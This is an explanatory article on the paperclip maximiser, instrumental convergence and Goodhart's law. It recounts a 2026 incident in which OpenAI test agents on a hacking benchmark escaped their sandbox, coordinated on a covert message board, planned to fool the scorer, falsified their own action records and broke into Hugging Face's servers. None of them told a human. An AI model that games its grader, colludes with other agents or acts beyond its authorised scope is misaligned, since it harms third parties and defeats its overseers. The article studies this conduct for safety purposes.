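# Paperclip maximisation in practice: AI agents whose pursuit of a score led to real intrusions

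## The paperclip maximiser and the ideas behind it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke out of their test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the intrusion on 21 July. The next day, in *The OpenAI Hack Was a Mini Paperclip Maximizer*, Miessler (2026) called the intrusion a real instance of a thought experiment that AI researchers had been arguing about for more than twenty years.

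The paperclip maximiser is an imaginary AI system, far more capable than any person, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It bears people no ill will, but it takes apart the things they need to live because it values only paperclips and whatever helps make them. People use the story to separate the question of how capable a system is from the question of whether its goals are good, since the two are easily confused, and hardly anyone offers it as a forecast.

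### Where the goal comes from

The paperclip example first appeared in print in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. The paper is about superintelligence, which Bostrom defined as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He first used paperclips to show that artificial minds need not have human motives. A superintelligence could have making paperclips as its sole goal and resist any attempt to change that goal. He later used them to describe an accident, in which a well-meaning team of programmers who never asked for paperclips makes "a big mistake" in designing the goal system, and the machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

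In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom retold the story with an AI that manages production in a factory. Its final goal is to maximise paperclip output, and it again converts the Earth to serve that goal. He called this "infrastructure profusion", in which a system turns everything within reach into equipment for its goal. He distinguished it from "perverse instantiation", in which a system satisfies a goal in a way that the people who set the goal would hate. For example, a system with the goal of making people smile paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins. Bostrom (2014) added that a system too weak to carry out such a plan might hide it until nobody could stop the system.

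Most people now know a simpler version of the story, which Miessler applied to the Hugging Face intrusion. Somebody tells an AI, "I want as many paperclips as possible", and it builds a robot army to harvest all the iron on the planet, including the iron in human blood. In this version, the fault lies in the instruction, which left out everything the speaker took for granted.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has written about AI risk since the 1990s, thinks this gets the idea wrong. He gave his own account in a podcast conversation published by his research institute, MIRI, as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018). Somebody had argued that people shouldn't stand in the way of minds smarter than themselves, since whatever such minds created would be worthwhile. Yudkowsky replied that he expected a "randomly rolled utility function" whose maximum happened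 to be a tiny molecular shape resembling a paperclip. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and a system that maximises it picks the actions with the highest expected number. The paperclip stood for something worthless even to a person with very broad sympathies.

He had two objections to the factory scenario. He said the first general AI will come out of a research laboratory, where people are not foolish enough to tell it to make paperclips. He also worried that nobody knows how to make a system acquire a particular goal and keep it, so the process that builds the system may give it a goal that no one chose. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* is an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, a forum that has hosted much of this debate. It distinguishes outer alignment failure, in which people give a system the wrong goal, from inner alignment failure, in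 which they aim for one goal but the system's internal processes settle on another.

It is slightly uncertain who first thought of the paperclip example. Yudkowsky told Harris that, as far as he knew, he did, but that it could have been Bostrom. The Alignment Forum's *Paperclip Maximizer* entry credited Bostrom, then both men, and then Yudkowsky, according to its edit history. The original meaning is less certain than either side suggests. In the mailing-list message that LessWrong editors consider the probable first mention, Yudkowsky wrote of "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". The lines the editors quote don't mention molecular shapes or how the goal arose, so the case for an original "inner" reading rests largely on what he said later.

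The disagreement between the two readings matters in practice because they call for different remedies. A more careful instruction helps if the problem is a careless one, but even a perfectly worded instruction may not help if training can leave a system with a goal that nobody specified.

### Intelligence does not bring good goals with it

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that a system's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake. The argument answers a common first reaction to the paperclip story, that such an intelligent system would not pursue such a stupid goal. Bostrom called the claim the orthogonality thesis, after the axes of a graph, which are at right angles so that a point can move along one without moving along the other. He uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean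 skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and that skill does not determine which ends a system pursues.

Yudkowsky argued for the same claim with a thought experiment in which a visitor from another dimension offers humanity a fortune for every paperclip it makes. People would make a great many, and they would keep growing food and doing research, because a starving or ignorant civilisation makes fewer paperclips. Highly competent paperclip-making is therefore possible. A system that pursued paperclips for their own sake would face the same factual question of which policy leads to the most paperclips, and Yudkowsky sees no reason why it should answer less well than people who were paid to make them.

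Some philosophers hold that there are moral truths and that anyone who fully grasps them is moved to act on them. If they are right, a sufficiently intelligent machine should become good. Bostrom replies that, even if such truths exist, a system might be excellent at working out how to achieve its goals and still lack whatever other faculty moral understanding requires. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that falls on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he can still be very good at planning how to get what he wants.

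The thesis is about what could exist, and Bostrom qualifies even that. He notes that a very simple system may have no room for complicated goals, and that a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Yudkowsky grants that humans are a partial exception, since making a person smarter can change what they value. Neither argument shows how likely a particular method of building AI is to produce a bad goal.

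That gap left room for a more practical objection. In *The Hugging Face Incident*, a July 2026 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander recalls that AI safety circles had treated the paperclip story as a "whipping boy" for about five years. Large language models had seemed to make it obsolete, because they learn to predict the next piece of a text and so imitate people, and a model that imitates a kind assistant behaves kindly. Alexander answers that companies later added training that rewards success at tasks such as coding and hacking, and that this training instils goals related to success. He regards the intrusion as a textbook case. It is at least the sort of event his account predicts, but one event can't show which goals, if any, the training produced.

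### Why different goals lead to similar behaviour

The orthogonality thesis alone gives no reason to fear a machine whose goal is to make paperclips or play chess. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, supplied a reason when he argued that a chess-playing robot built without special precautions would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety (Omohundro, 2008).

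*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a transcript that covers the same argument, derives these results from a minimal definition of an intelligent system: one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. A chess robot can't play once someone has switched it off, so any action that lets this happen scores very badly by the robot's own measure. More computing power, energy and time would improve its chess, as they would improve performance at nearly anything else. If getting past a barrier serves the goal, the barrier is one more problem to solve. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, put the point about shutdown as "You can't bring the coffee if you're dead," a remark that Yudkowsky repeated to Harris.

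Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis in a 2012 paper. An instrumental goal is one that a system pursues because it helps to reach another goal, as a person might seek a driving licence to take a job. The thesis is that some instrumental goals are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom listed self-preservation, keeping one's present goals intact, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He disliked Omohundro's word "drives" because it suggests an urge, and he noted that nobody has a drive to file a tax return even though doing so serves almost everybody's aims.

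A modest goal does not by itself remove the pressure. Bostrom considers an agent whose whole aim is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use spare resources to check the count again and again, with each check worth a little less than the last. Yudkowsky gave a version with arithmetic in *AI Alignment*, a 2016 MIRI talk at Stanford. A robot scores 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. If *p* is the robot's estimate of the probability that the cauldron is full, its expected score is 1 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*), which equals *p*. The robot keeps pouring because *p* can always get closer to 1.

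Both examples assume that the agent gives up nothing it values by making the extra effort. Bostrom states this condition, but popular versions tend to omit it. The robot would stop pouring if each bucket carried a penalty or if it had a competing use for its time. Bostrom also says that agents may find expansion not worth the effort if they lack easy ways to gain resources or face competitors of similar strength. The thesis predicts the kind of thing an agent will seek, but not the particular steps it will take.

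*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) makes a sharper objection. It argues that a chess program searches only among chess moves and that its goal has no meaning outside that space, so it makes no sense to talk of the program stealing computers to win more games. This seems right for an ordinary chess engine, because breaking into a server is not a legal move, however much computing power the engine has. The argument is weaker for a system that can run commands on a computer and contact other machines, because outside systems are then within the space it searches. The agents in OpenAI's test could take such actions. OpenAI reports that they devoted a substantial amount of computation to reaching the open internet so that they could solve the test problem, which makes internet access an instrumental goal in Bostrom's sense.

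### Terms for describing real systems

The thought experiment is described in terms of final goals and utility functions, which nobody can observe directly in today's AI models. Accounts of real incidents use more concrete terms.

An agent is a program that carries out a task through a series of actions, using the result of each to choose the next. For example, a travel assistant is an agent if it searches for flights, compares prices and books a seat, but not if it only answers questions about flights. An agent's measured objective is the score, reward or pass mark that people train it on or tell it to achieve, which can differ from what they want. If a call centre's managers want satisfied callers but pay staff by the number of calls they close in an hour, that number is the measured objective.

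A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing systems, and a scorer is the program or model that decides whether an agent has passed a task. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts tasks many times, and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour came before a high score. This can strengthen behaviour the trainer did not want, as when a dog given treats learns to beg. Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they act. This text is called the chain of thought, and it may leave out part of the reasoning.

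A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that should keep an agent's actions from reaching other systems. An agent's scope is the set of systems and methods that somebody has authorised it to use. A plumber hired to mend the kitchen tap may turn off the water but may not go through the bedroom drawers, even if the bedroom door is open. An out-of-bounds action is any action outside the scope, whether or not it succeeds, so trying a locked bedroom door counts too.

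A side effect is a change in the world that results from pursuing an objective but is not counted in it. For example, a courier who is paid per parcel may block a neighbour's driveway at every stop without losing any pay.

Specification gaming means literally satisfying a measured objective without achieving what its designers intended. It is called reward hacking when a reward or a grader is involved. In an example from Omohundro's talk, a robot whose objective is to maximise its internal count of chess victories can raise the count without playing chess.

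### What "hyperfocused" describes

In its preliminary disclosure of the July intrusion, dated 21 July 2026, OpenAI wrote that all the evidence suggested the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym", a benchmark of 898 software-exploitation tasks, and had gone to extreme lengths for "a rather narrow testing goal". Many people have used the word "hyperfocused" to describe the intrusion, and the phrase "objective hyperfocus" was formed from it. The phrase means that an agent keeps pursuing a measured objective, and escalates, at the expense of limits and other people's interests. It does not cover an agent that tries a forbidden route once and gives up, or one that works for days within its scope.

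Investigators can establish all of this behaviour from records of what an agent did, but the same records can fit several accounts of what the system wants, if it wants anything. Alexander alone describes three kinds of goal that training on task success might produce: to succeed at the current task, to repeat the sorts of action that earned reward in the past, and to gain capabilities that make success more likely in general. Miessler offers a simpler explanation, that OpenAI told the model to crack the benchmark "at any cost" and the model complied. OpenAI does not use that wording in its disclosure, but does say that the evaluation prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation through complex attack paths.

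"Hyperfocused" also has a risk that Bostrom saw in the word "drives". It usually describes a person too absorbed in something to notice anything else, so readers may imagine that state of mind in the machine, although OpenAI's evidence was about what the models did.

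## How a benchmark test led agents to break into Hugging Face

On 21 July, one day after connecting its models to the break-in, OpenAI called them "hyperfocused". Two fuller accounts followed on 26 August 2026. One is a technical report by OpenAI with a dated table of events. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructs what the agents did and the reasons they gave. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI agents can do. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely when they may not be trustworthy. The two accounts largely agree on what happened but differ on what the agents were trying to achieve.

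### What the test asked for

Each ExploitGym task points an agent to a known software flaw and asks it to use that flaw to break into a running copy of the software. An agent that succeeds can read a "flag", a piece of arbitrary data, and submit it as proof of entry. The instructions told agents to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other route would count as a failure. OpenAI wanted to measure whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, and a flag that an agent gets some other way is no evidence of that skill.

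The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets can't be broken by the permitted method. They didn't include impossible tasks on purpose, but it is often hard to tell in advance whether a flaw is serious enough to let an attacker in.

OpenAI switched off several protections for the test. These included classifiers, separate programs that block risky hacking in its commercial products, because they would have kept OpenAI from seeing how well the models could hack. The agents also ran without the standing instructions that OpenAI gives its products and without a second model checking risky actions before they happened. That left the sandbox as the main barrier. Agents had no direct connection to the internet and could install software packages only through an internal repository that they all shared, which fetched the packages from public sources.

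Wijk and colleagues found that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI already sold to customers. They couldn't rule out a small contribution from other models. They call the research model HPIM, from OpenAI's description of it as a highly persistent internal model. It was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work well with other agents, among other things. Only a few OpenAI staff used it, and the company had no plans to release it. As Wijk and colleagues understood it, OpenAI had neither removed its refusals nor built it to misbehave for research purposes.

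### Warnings in June and early July

Since May, agents had been using the package repository during training to leave one another notes. On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym benchmark gained administrator rights over the repository. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the repository to exchange messages and reach other machines, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

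The agents' traffic caused an outage in the repository late on 4 July. OpenAI's responders discovered only then that agents had taken it over. The responders rebuilt it, closed the route the agents had used and wiped the old messages. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also says that the people in charge of incident response did not yet see the significance of the agents' notes. The repair fixed one flaw in the repository but left in place the impossible tasks that gave agents a reason to look for another. The research model that returned to the test had been in training while the first message board existed.

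### How isolated agents found one another

OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in the new round of tests, and each agent was supposed to work alone. The amount of reasoning an agent could do before it had to stop varied widely, and some could run for days.

Shortly after midnight on 8 July (all times are UTC), an agent reached a public web page through the rebuilt repository. A first improvised message board appeared that afternoon. An agent that later named itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, started the important one at about 23:00. It had concluded that its task was impossible because the target program discards whatever the flaw produces, leaving an attacker nothing to build on. It had noticed other agents using the same repository, so it left a note there asking for ideas.

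Other agents found the notes while looking for ways around their own tasks. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board," one wrote in its chain of thought. Three hours after the first note, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. In those first hours, many were trying to find proper solutions together, which already went against the design of the test. By 10 July, most of the messages were about tricking the scorer. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

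By then the agents could produce the passing answer to every task without breaking into anything. Within an hour of the board's creation, one agent had proposed a way to calculate the flag for any task from public information. Another later extracted a real flag from its target and confirmed that the calculated one matched.

They held back because of the research paper that describes ExploitGym. Agents had found it and inferred that the scorer would compare the flag with the right answer, and that a model would then read the record of the agent's actions to see whether it had obtained the flag through the intended flaw. An agent that had merely seen its calculated flag described itself as "poisoned", because it expected the scorer to find this in its record and fail it. Agents warned newcomers not to look at their calculated flags.

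OpenAI had not built the second check. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have achieved a perfect score by submitting the flags they had calculated. Almost all their effort to get past the scorer over the following days, including much of what they did at Hugging Face, was directed at this nonexistent check.

### A division of labour

On the morning of 9 July, an agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget joined the board. The published account calls it PHASEONE[big], because OpenAI redacted part of its name. PHASEONE10841 shared its notes with it, and PHASEONE[big] started assigning work to other agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents they picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to it.

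Much of this work aimed either to make the test system swap its target programs for altered versions that an agent could break in the intended way, or to learn how the scorer worked in order to interfere with it. Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and small tests of this succeeded in about 7% of the transcripts. In the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues saw, the falsification was aimed at the automated scorer, not at people.

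The agents developed rules for working together. They used words such as HOLD and VETO to stop others from interfering with shared equipment. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically so that others could verify the sender. Sometimes the agents followed the rules in form only. One agent announced a risky step, waited about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came.

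How much the cooperation achieved is unclear. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent, even with a very large budget, probably could not have reached. For example, an agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it can't learn how the scorer treats that answer, but it can arrange for a report to reach other agents. But the agents had still not found a general way past the scorer by 13 July, and some of their projects rested on poor guesses. They noticed that their environments sometimes reset, and used very little data to predict, incorrectly, when the next reset would happen.

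### The intrusion

On the same morning, 9 July, PHASEONE10841 found that Hugging Face hosted a restricted dataset containing another AI model's attempts at CyberGym, a benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. It asked the board whether anyone had a way to log in. At about the same time, agents took over a CyberGym installation that a customer was running at Modal, a cloud computing company. This gave them much freer access to the internet. Modal has confirmed that the agents did not compromise its own platform.

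At about 09:40 on 10 July, an agent called 38148c found access credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally left in a public dataset, and posted them to the board. OpenAI counts 14 credentials. Agents spent the rest of the day asking for access to private datasets, sometimes through the ordinary request form, and a few of these requests succeeded.

The attack on Hugging Face's own systems began early on 11 July, when the same agent uploaded a specially prepared dataset that made a server disclose internal data, including credentials for live systems. After a second agent repeated the attack and posted the method, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and joined in. At about 16:00, an agent called JAN183411 managed to run its own commands on a server, and agents used this access to spread to other machines.

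According to OpenAI's report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 servers that process datasets for Hugging Face's users. They gained administrator-level access to groups of machines less than 13 hours after first running code on one machine. They collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts, the company's private network and its internal messaging system, and they copied some private data, including a 731 MB CyberGym file from a user's account. They also downloaded four private code repositories. On 13 July they altered a private repository and proposed a change to its code, but the change never reached Hugging Face's live software.

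About 700 agents took part. Wijk and colleagues estimate that by the afternoon of 11 July, roughly 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned the attack. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, they found that more than 90% quickly joined, although some may have taken part only briefly.

That last figure covers only agents that had found an unauthorised message board and settled on it before the attack began. Few of them stayed out of the attack. Most agents in the test never settled on the board, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, so the 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the total. Of the 1,200 or so agents that used the board by 13 July, some 500 took no part in the attack.

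The attack had mostly died down before Hugging Face blocked it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at once. All eleven agents that Wijk and colleagues' analysis had identified as the main coordinators were gone by early that day. The investigators don't know why, but they suspect that an outside process killed many of the agents. The rest continued until Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. One agent then mistook the errors it was getting for signs of an overloaded service and decided to wait for it to recover.

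### How the companies found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first and announced on 16 July that an AI agent had compromised its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

On 19 July, an alert about something other than the Hugging Face intrusion led OpenAI to its own agents. Agents taking ExploitGym were still active inside OpenAI's network and had gained control of machines behind the package repository. In a separate run, agents powered by a different unreleased model had found signing keys that earlier agents had left in the repository, and had used them to make themselves administrators again. OpenAI's responders began shutting the tests down. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials in an outside account that the agents had been using for storage. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced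 two of these during its own investigation.

OpenAI therefore connected its agents to the break-in nine days after it began, by tracing a different break-in. It says the system it now uses to monitor agents' chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI is judging the new system on a case it already knows about.

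### How the investigators worked

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between late July and mid-August. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate. By the last visit, they had the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each a full record of an agent's actions and chain of thought.

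The roughly 285 transcripts they had on their first two visits turned out to contain less than half of the activity connected with the attack. To check how complete the final set was, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They found the exact action in 93 cases and a likely author in another six, and concluded that they had a little over 90% of what the agents had done on the board.

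Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. The three investigators could not read all of that in six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI analysts running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The AI analysts made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another made up differences between two datasets. The AI analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, so Wijk and colleagues warn that their account may be too charitable to the agents. The investigators did not notice the AI analysts lying, but they are not confident that they would have.

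OpenAI also set some of the investigation's limits. It chose the dates and agreed the questions in advance, and those questions did not include how training had produced the behaviour. It could remove anything that was not already public, and it let the investigators quote only thirty excerpts from the chains of thought, so they had to paraphrase the rest. It had deactivated the research model, so nobody could rerun the test on it. Wijk and colleagues state that they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They add that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their decisions about the text.

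Computer logs, the message board and Hugging Face's own investigation provide strong evidence of what happened. Claims about why the agents acted are less certain because they rely on what the agents wrote, which may leave out part of their reasoning, and often on an AI analyst's summary of what they wrote.

### Answers or information about the scorer

In its first disclosure, OpenAI wrote that the agents had broken in "to obtain test solutions directly from Hugging Face's production database". According to the technical report, they "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", which OpenAI classes as reward hacking.

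Wijk and colleagues think instead that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. To check this, they had an AI analyst read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, on the morning of 11 July, and label every reason each agent gave.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Getting the scorer's code, information about it or access to it | 97 |
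| Finding a solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared equipment or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nearly every agent had several reasons, and the first two were almost equally common. When the analyst had to pick one main reason per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Records of earlier attempts might contain a solution, a clue about the scoring, or both.

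The numbers alone are inconclusive, but the agents' situation makes the investigators' view more convincing. A solution to an ExploitGym task is a working attack that uses the intended flaw, and the flag is only the proof that the attack worked. The agents could calculate their flags, so they didn't need to steal them. An agent with a difficult but possible task could still have used someone else's solution to earn its flag in a way that would survive the check. But an impossible task had no solution to steal. Many agents on the board were already sure that their tasks were impossible, and by OpenAI's count nearly all the tasks they discussed there were ones that no model has ever solved. An agent with an impossible task needed a way to make its flag look properly earned, and for that it had to know what the scorer would look at.

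OpenAI's description is accurate for some of the agents but incomplete for most. Agents did search for datasets containing solutions, including the CyberGym file they took. OpenAI also reports that its models tried to hide their cheating from the scorer, but it doesn't connect this to the attack on Hugging Face, so a reader could easily conclude that the agents broke in only to steal answers. According to the investigators, most of the agents already had the answers and broke in to learn how their cheating would be detected, although no one was checking for it.

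OpenAI's instructions had said that only the intended flaw counted. The agents' mistaken belief that a check would enforce this rule is important because it shows they understood the rule well enough to predict how somebody might enforce it. They then treated the check as something to defeat.

Most of the agents had no clear idea how Hugging Face would help. JAN183411 hoped to find hidden records of other agents' attempts at its task and wrote that "even if all failed, logs could have novel exploration". PHASEONE[big] hoped that the ExploitGym targets might run on Hugging Face's machines, although it recognised this was unlikely. The agents it sent to check found no connection. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the break-in produced any useful information about the scorer, and give this as one reason interest in the break-in faded on 12 July.

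### What the agents wrote about their conduct

The agents generally knew that they were outside their scope. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Wijk and colleagues found no agent that thought the attack was an intended part of the task, though they searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary for general readers, also describes the actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

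Agents that knew the attack was out of scope rarely stopped. One acknowledged that it was "outside intended scope" and continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Its second reason, that its peers were doing it, had nothing to do with the score. Many agents that arrived on the board during the attack looked for a team to join without much thought about whether it would help with their own task. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some settings, so a request from another agent may have looked like a legitimate instruction. The investigators did not have the chance to test this.

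Some agents went further and risked their own tasks for the group. For instance, they tried to bring down their own target programs to see whether the system would replace those programs with the altered versions. If it didn't, the agent would almost certainly fail its task. One coordinator told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". On 9 July another volunteer tried to force its environment to reset. Its transcript ends shortly afterwards, and the others warned one another not to repeat the test.

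Wijk and colleagues see a good deal of altruism in this, and noticed no agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing. But part of it could also be explained by how little some agents thought they had to lose. Recruiters looked for agents that had almost used up their budgets or had been "poisoned", and these agents thought they were unlikely to pass anyway. "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational," wrote one that still had a very large budget. Agents that thought they had something to lose could be more careful. The agent that first suggested arranging for reports after submission removed its own device minutes before submitting, because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the likely benefit.

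Even so, these agents differed from a system that pursues only its own score, because they often worked towards passing marks on other agents' ExploitGym tasks as well as their own.

A few agents refused or held back. One recognised another agent's uploads to Hugging Face as malicious and decided not to get involved. A second could have restarted or deleted Hugging Face's servers but chose not to on ethical grounds, though it kept using the stolen credentials. A third had found a way to send email from the installation at Modal and wanted to ask a researcher for access to a private dataset, but first it asked the board for permission. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the third agent dropped the plan. In its notes, it named the objector as 38148C, apparently the same agent that had posted the Hugging Face credentials and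 uploaded the first malicious dataset.

The last example suggests that the agents observed some limits, though odd ones. If the name is right, the same agent objected to sending a polite but unsolicited email but not to using other people's credentials or attacking a company's servers. Wijk and colleagues found other small adjustments of this kind, but concluded that ethical concerns rarely made a material difference to what the agents did.

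No agent told a human what was happening. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some decided it was not their job, and others thought they had no way to do it and did not look for one. One agent that had just recognised the evidence of a serious breach wrote, "We can notify? No user." A few raised their concerns on the message board, which they seemed to treat as a suitable authority.

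## Why maximising a score damages what the score leaves out

The ExploitGym score did not count damage to other people's computers, so an agent lost no marks for breaking into Hugging Face. But every score leaves something out, and schools, companies and governments regularly use such scores without disaster. Researchers have tried to work out when pursuing a score hard does damage and what might prevent it.

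### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People usually shorten this to the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) gives an example from Hanoi under French rule. The authorities wanted fewer rats, so they paid a bounty for each tail. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed and supply more tails.

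*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can diverge from a goal. In the regressional variant, the measure equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for high noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. If ability and noise follow bell curves of equal width, a player who measures 4 points above average can be expected to be only 2 points above average in ability.

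This is disappointing, but the player is still a good choice. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* concludes that even weak optimisation of a measure raises the chance of missing the target. In the regressional case, missing the target can only mean that results fall short of what the measure suggested, because selecting on the measure still beats choosing at random.

The other three variants can do more damage:

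- In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds in ordinary cases breaks down in extreme ones. An instrument may read too low once the wind exceeds its design limit, so its readings no longer predict storm damage in the same way.
- In the causal variant, somebody acts on the measure and cuts its link to the goal. A teacher who alters pupils' grades raises the measure without teaching them anything.
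- In the adversarial variant, someone with different aims responds to the measure, as the rat catchers did.

The July agents' attempts to interfere with the scorer combined the last two, because the agents had their own objective and acted directly on the measure.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising a measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure is very wrong. If large errors are extremely rare, even the highest scores mostly reflect real quality, but if they are more common, the highest scores tend to come from the cases where the measure is most wrong.

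*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example of how maximising a reward can lower quality. A language model can give three answers, whose true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. It gives each of the first two 49% of the time and the third 2% of the time. The reward is weighted 60% on true quality and 40% on an irrelevant feature that the third answer has in abundance, so the rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Anyone who checks a sample of ordinary answers will mostly see the first two, and the better of those gets a higher reward. But a system that maximises the reward will always give the third answer, and average quality will fall from 0.74 to 0.40.

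Training creates this pressure, but so does picking the highest-scoring of many outputs or repeatedly revising a prompt to raise a score (Wahi, 2026, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*).

Goodhart's law explains why a high benchmark score may be a poor measure of an agent's skill, but not why pursuing the score would hurt a company that had no part in the test.

### When everything draws on the same resources

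*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) offers an explanation based on shared resources. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but a robot's score depends on only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so once the world reaches the limit, nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. Each attribute also has a floor below which it can't fall. The robot keeps changing the world to raise its score and eventually gets as close to the maximum as the limit allows.

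Their first theorem is that if the robot settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the score will be at its lowest possible value. If one of them were still above that value, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that does count, and get a higher score, so its score would not yet be at the maximum.

The second theorem is that, for any level of welfare, however low, the robot will end up at or below that level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete score if, roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. That condition is typical of a world with diminishing returns, where each extra unit of something adds less welfare or uses more resources than the last.

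Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total welfare is the sum of these four values, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The score counts only revenue and engagement because these are easier to measure. The values in the table are invented to fit this example, and none can fall below zero.

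| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Score | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest score | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Up to the middle row, the score and welfare rise together, so a designer who checked the system at that point would conclude that the score worked well. After that, welfare falls, dropping almost 2 points as the score gains its last 0.14 points.

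The result depends on assumptions that often fail. Many things don't compete with anything the robot wants, so it has no reason to touch them. If the omitted attributes can't fall far, the loss is limited, as it is in the table. The theorems also describe where the process ends but don't establish when the damage occurs, and real agents run out of time and money. The robot in the model has no concern for people beyond its score, whereas companies try to train language models to have some.

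Another assumption is that the robot can always gain by doing more of what the score counts. This is not true of a pass mark, because an agent that has passed can gain only more certainty that it passed. Yudkowsky's robot kept pouring water into the cauldron for that reason. If the task is impossible, the agent never passes, so it never reaches this stopping point. In July, the resources the agents could reach included Hugging Face's.

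### A worked example

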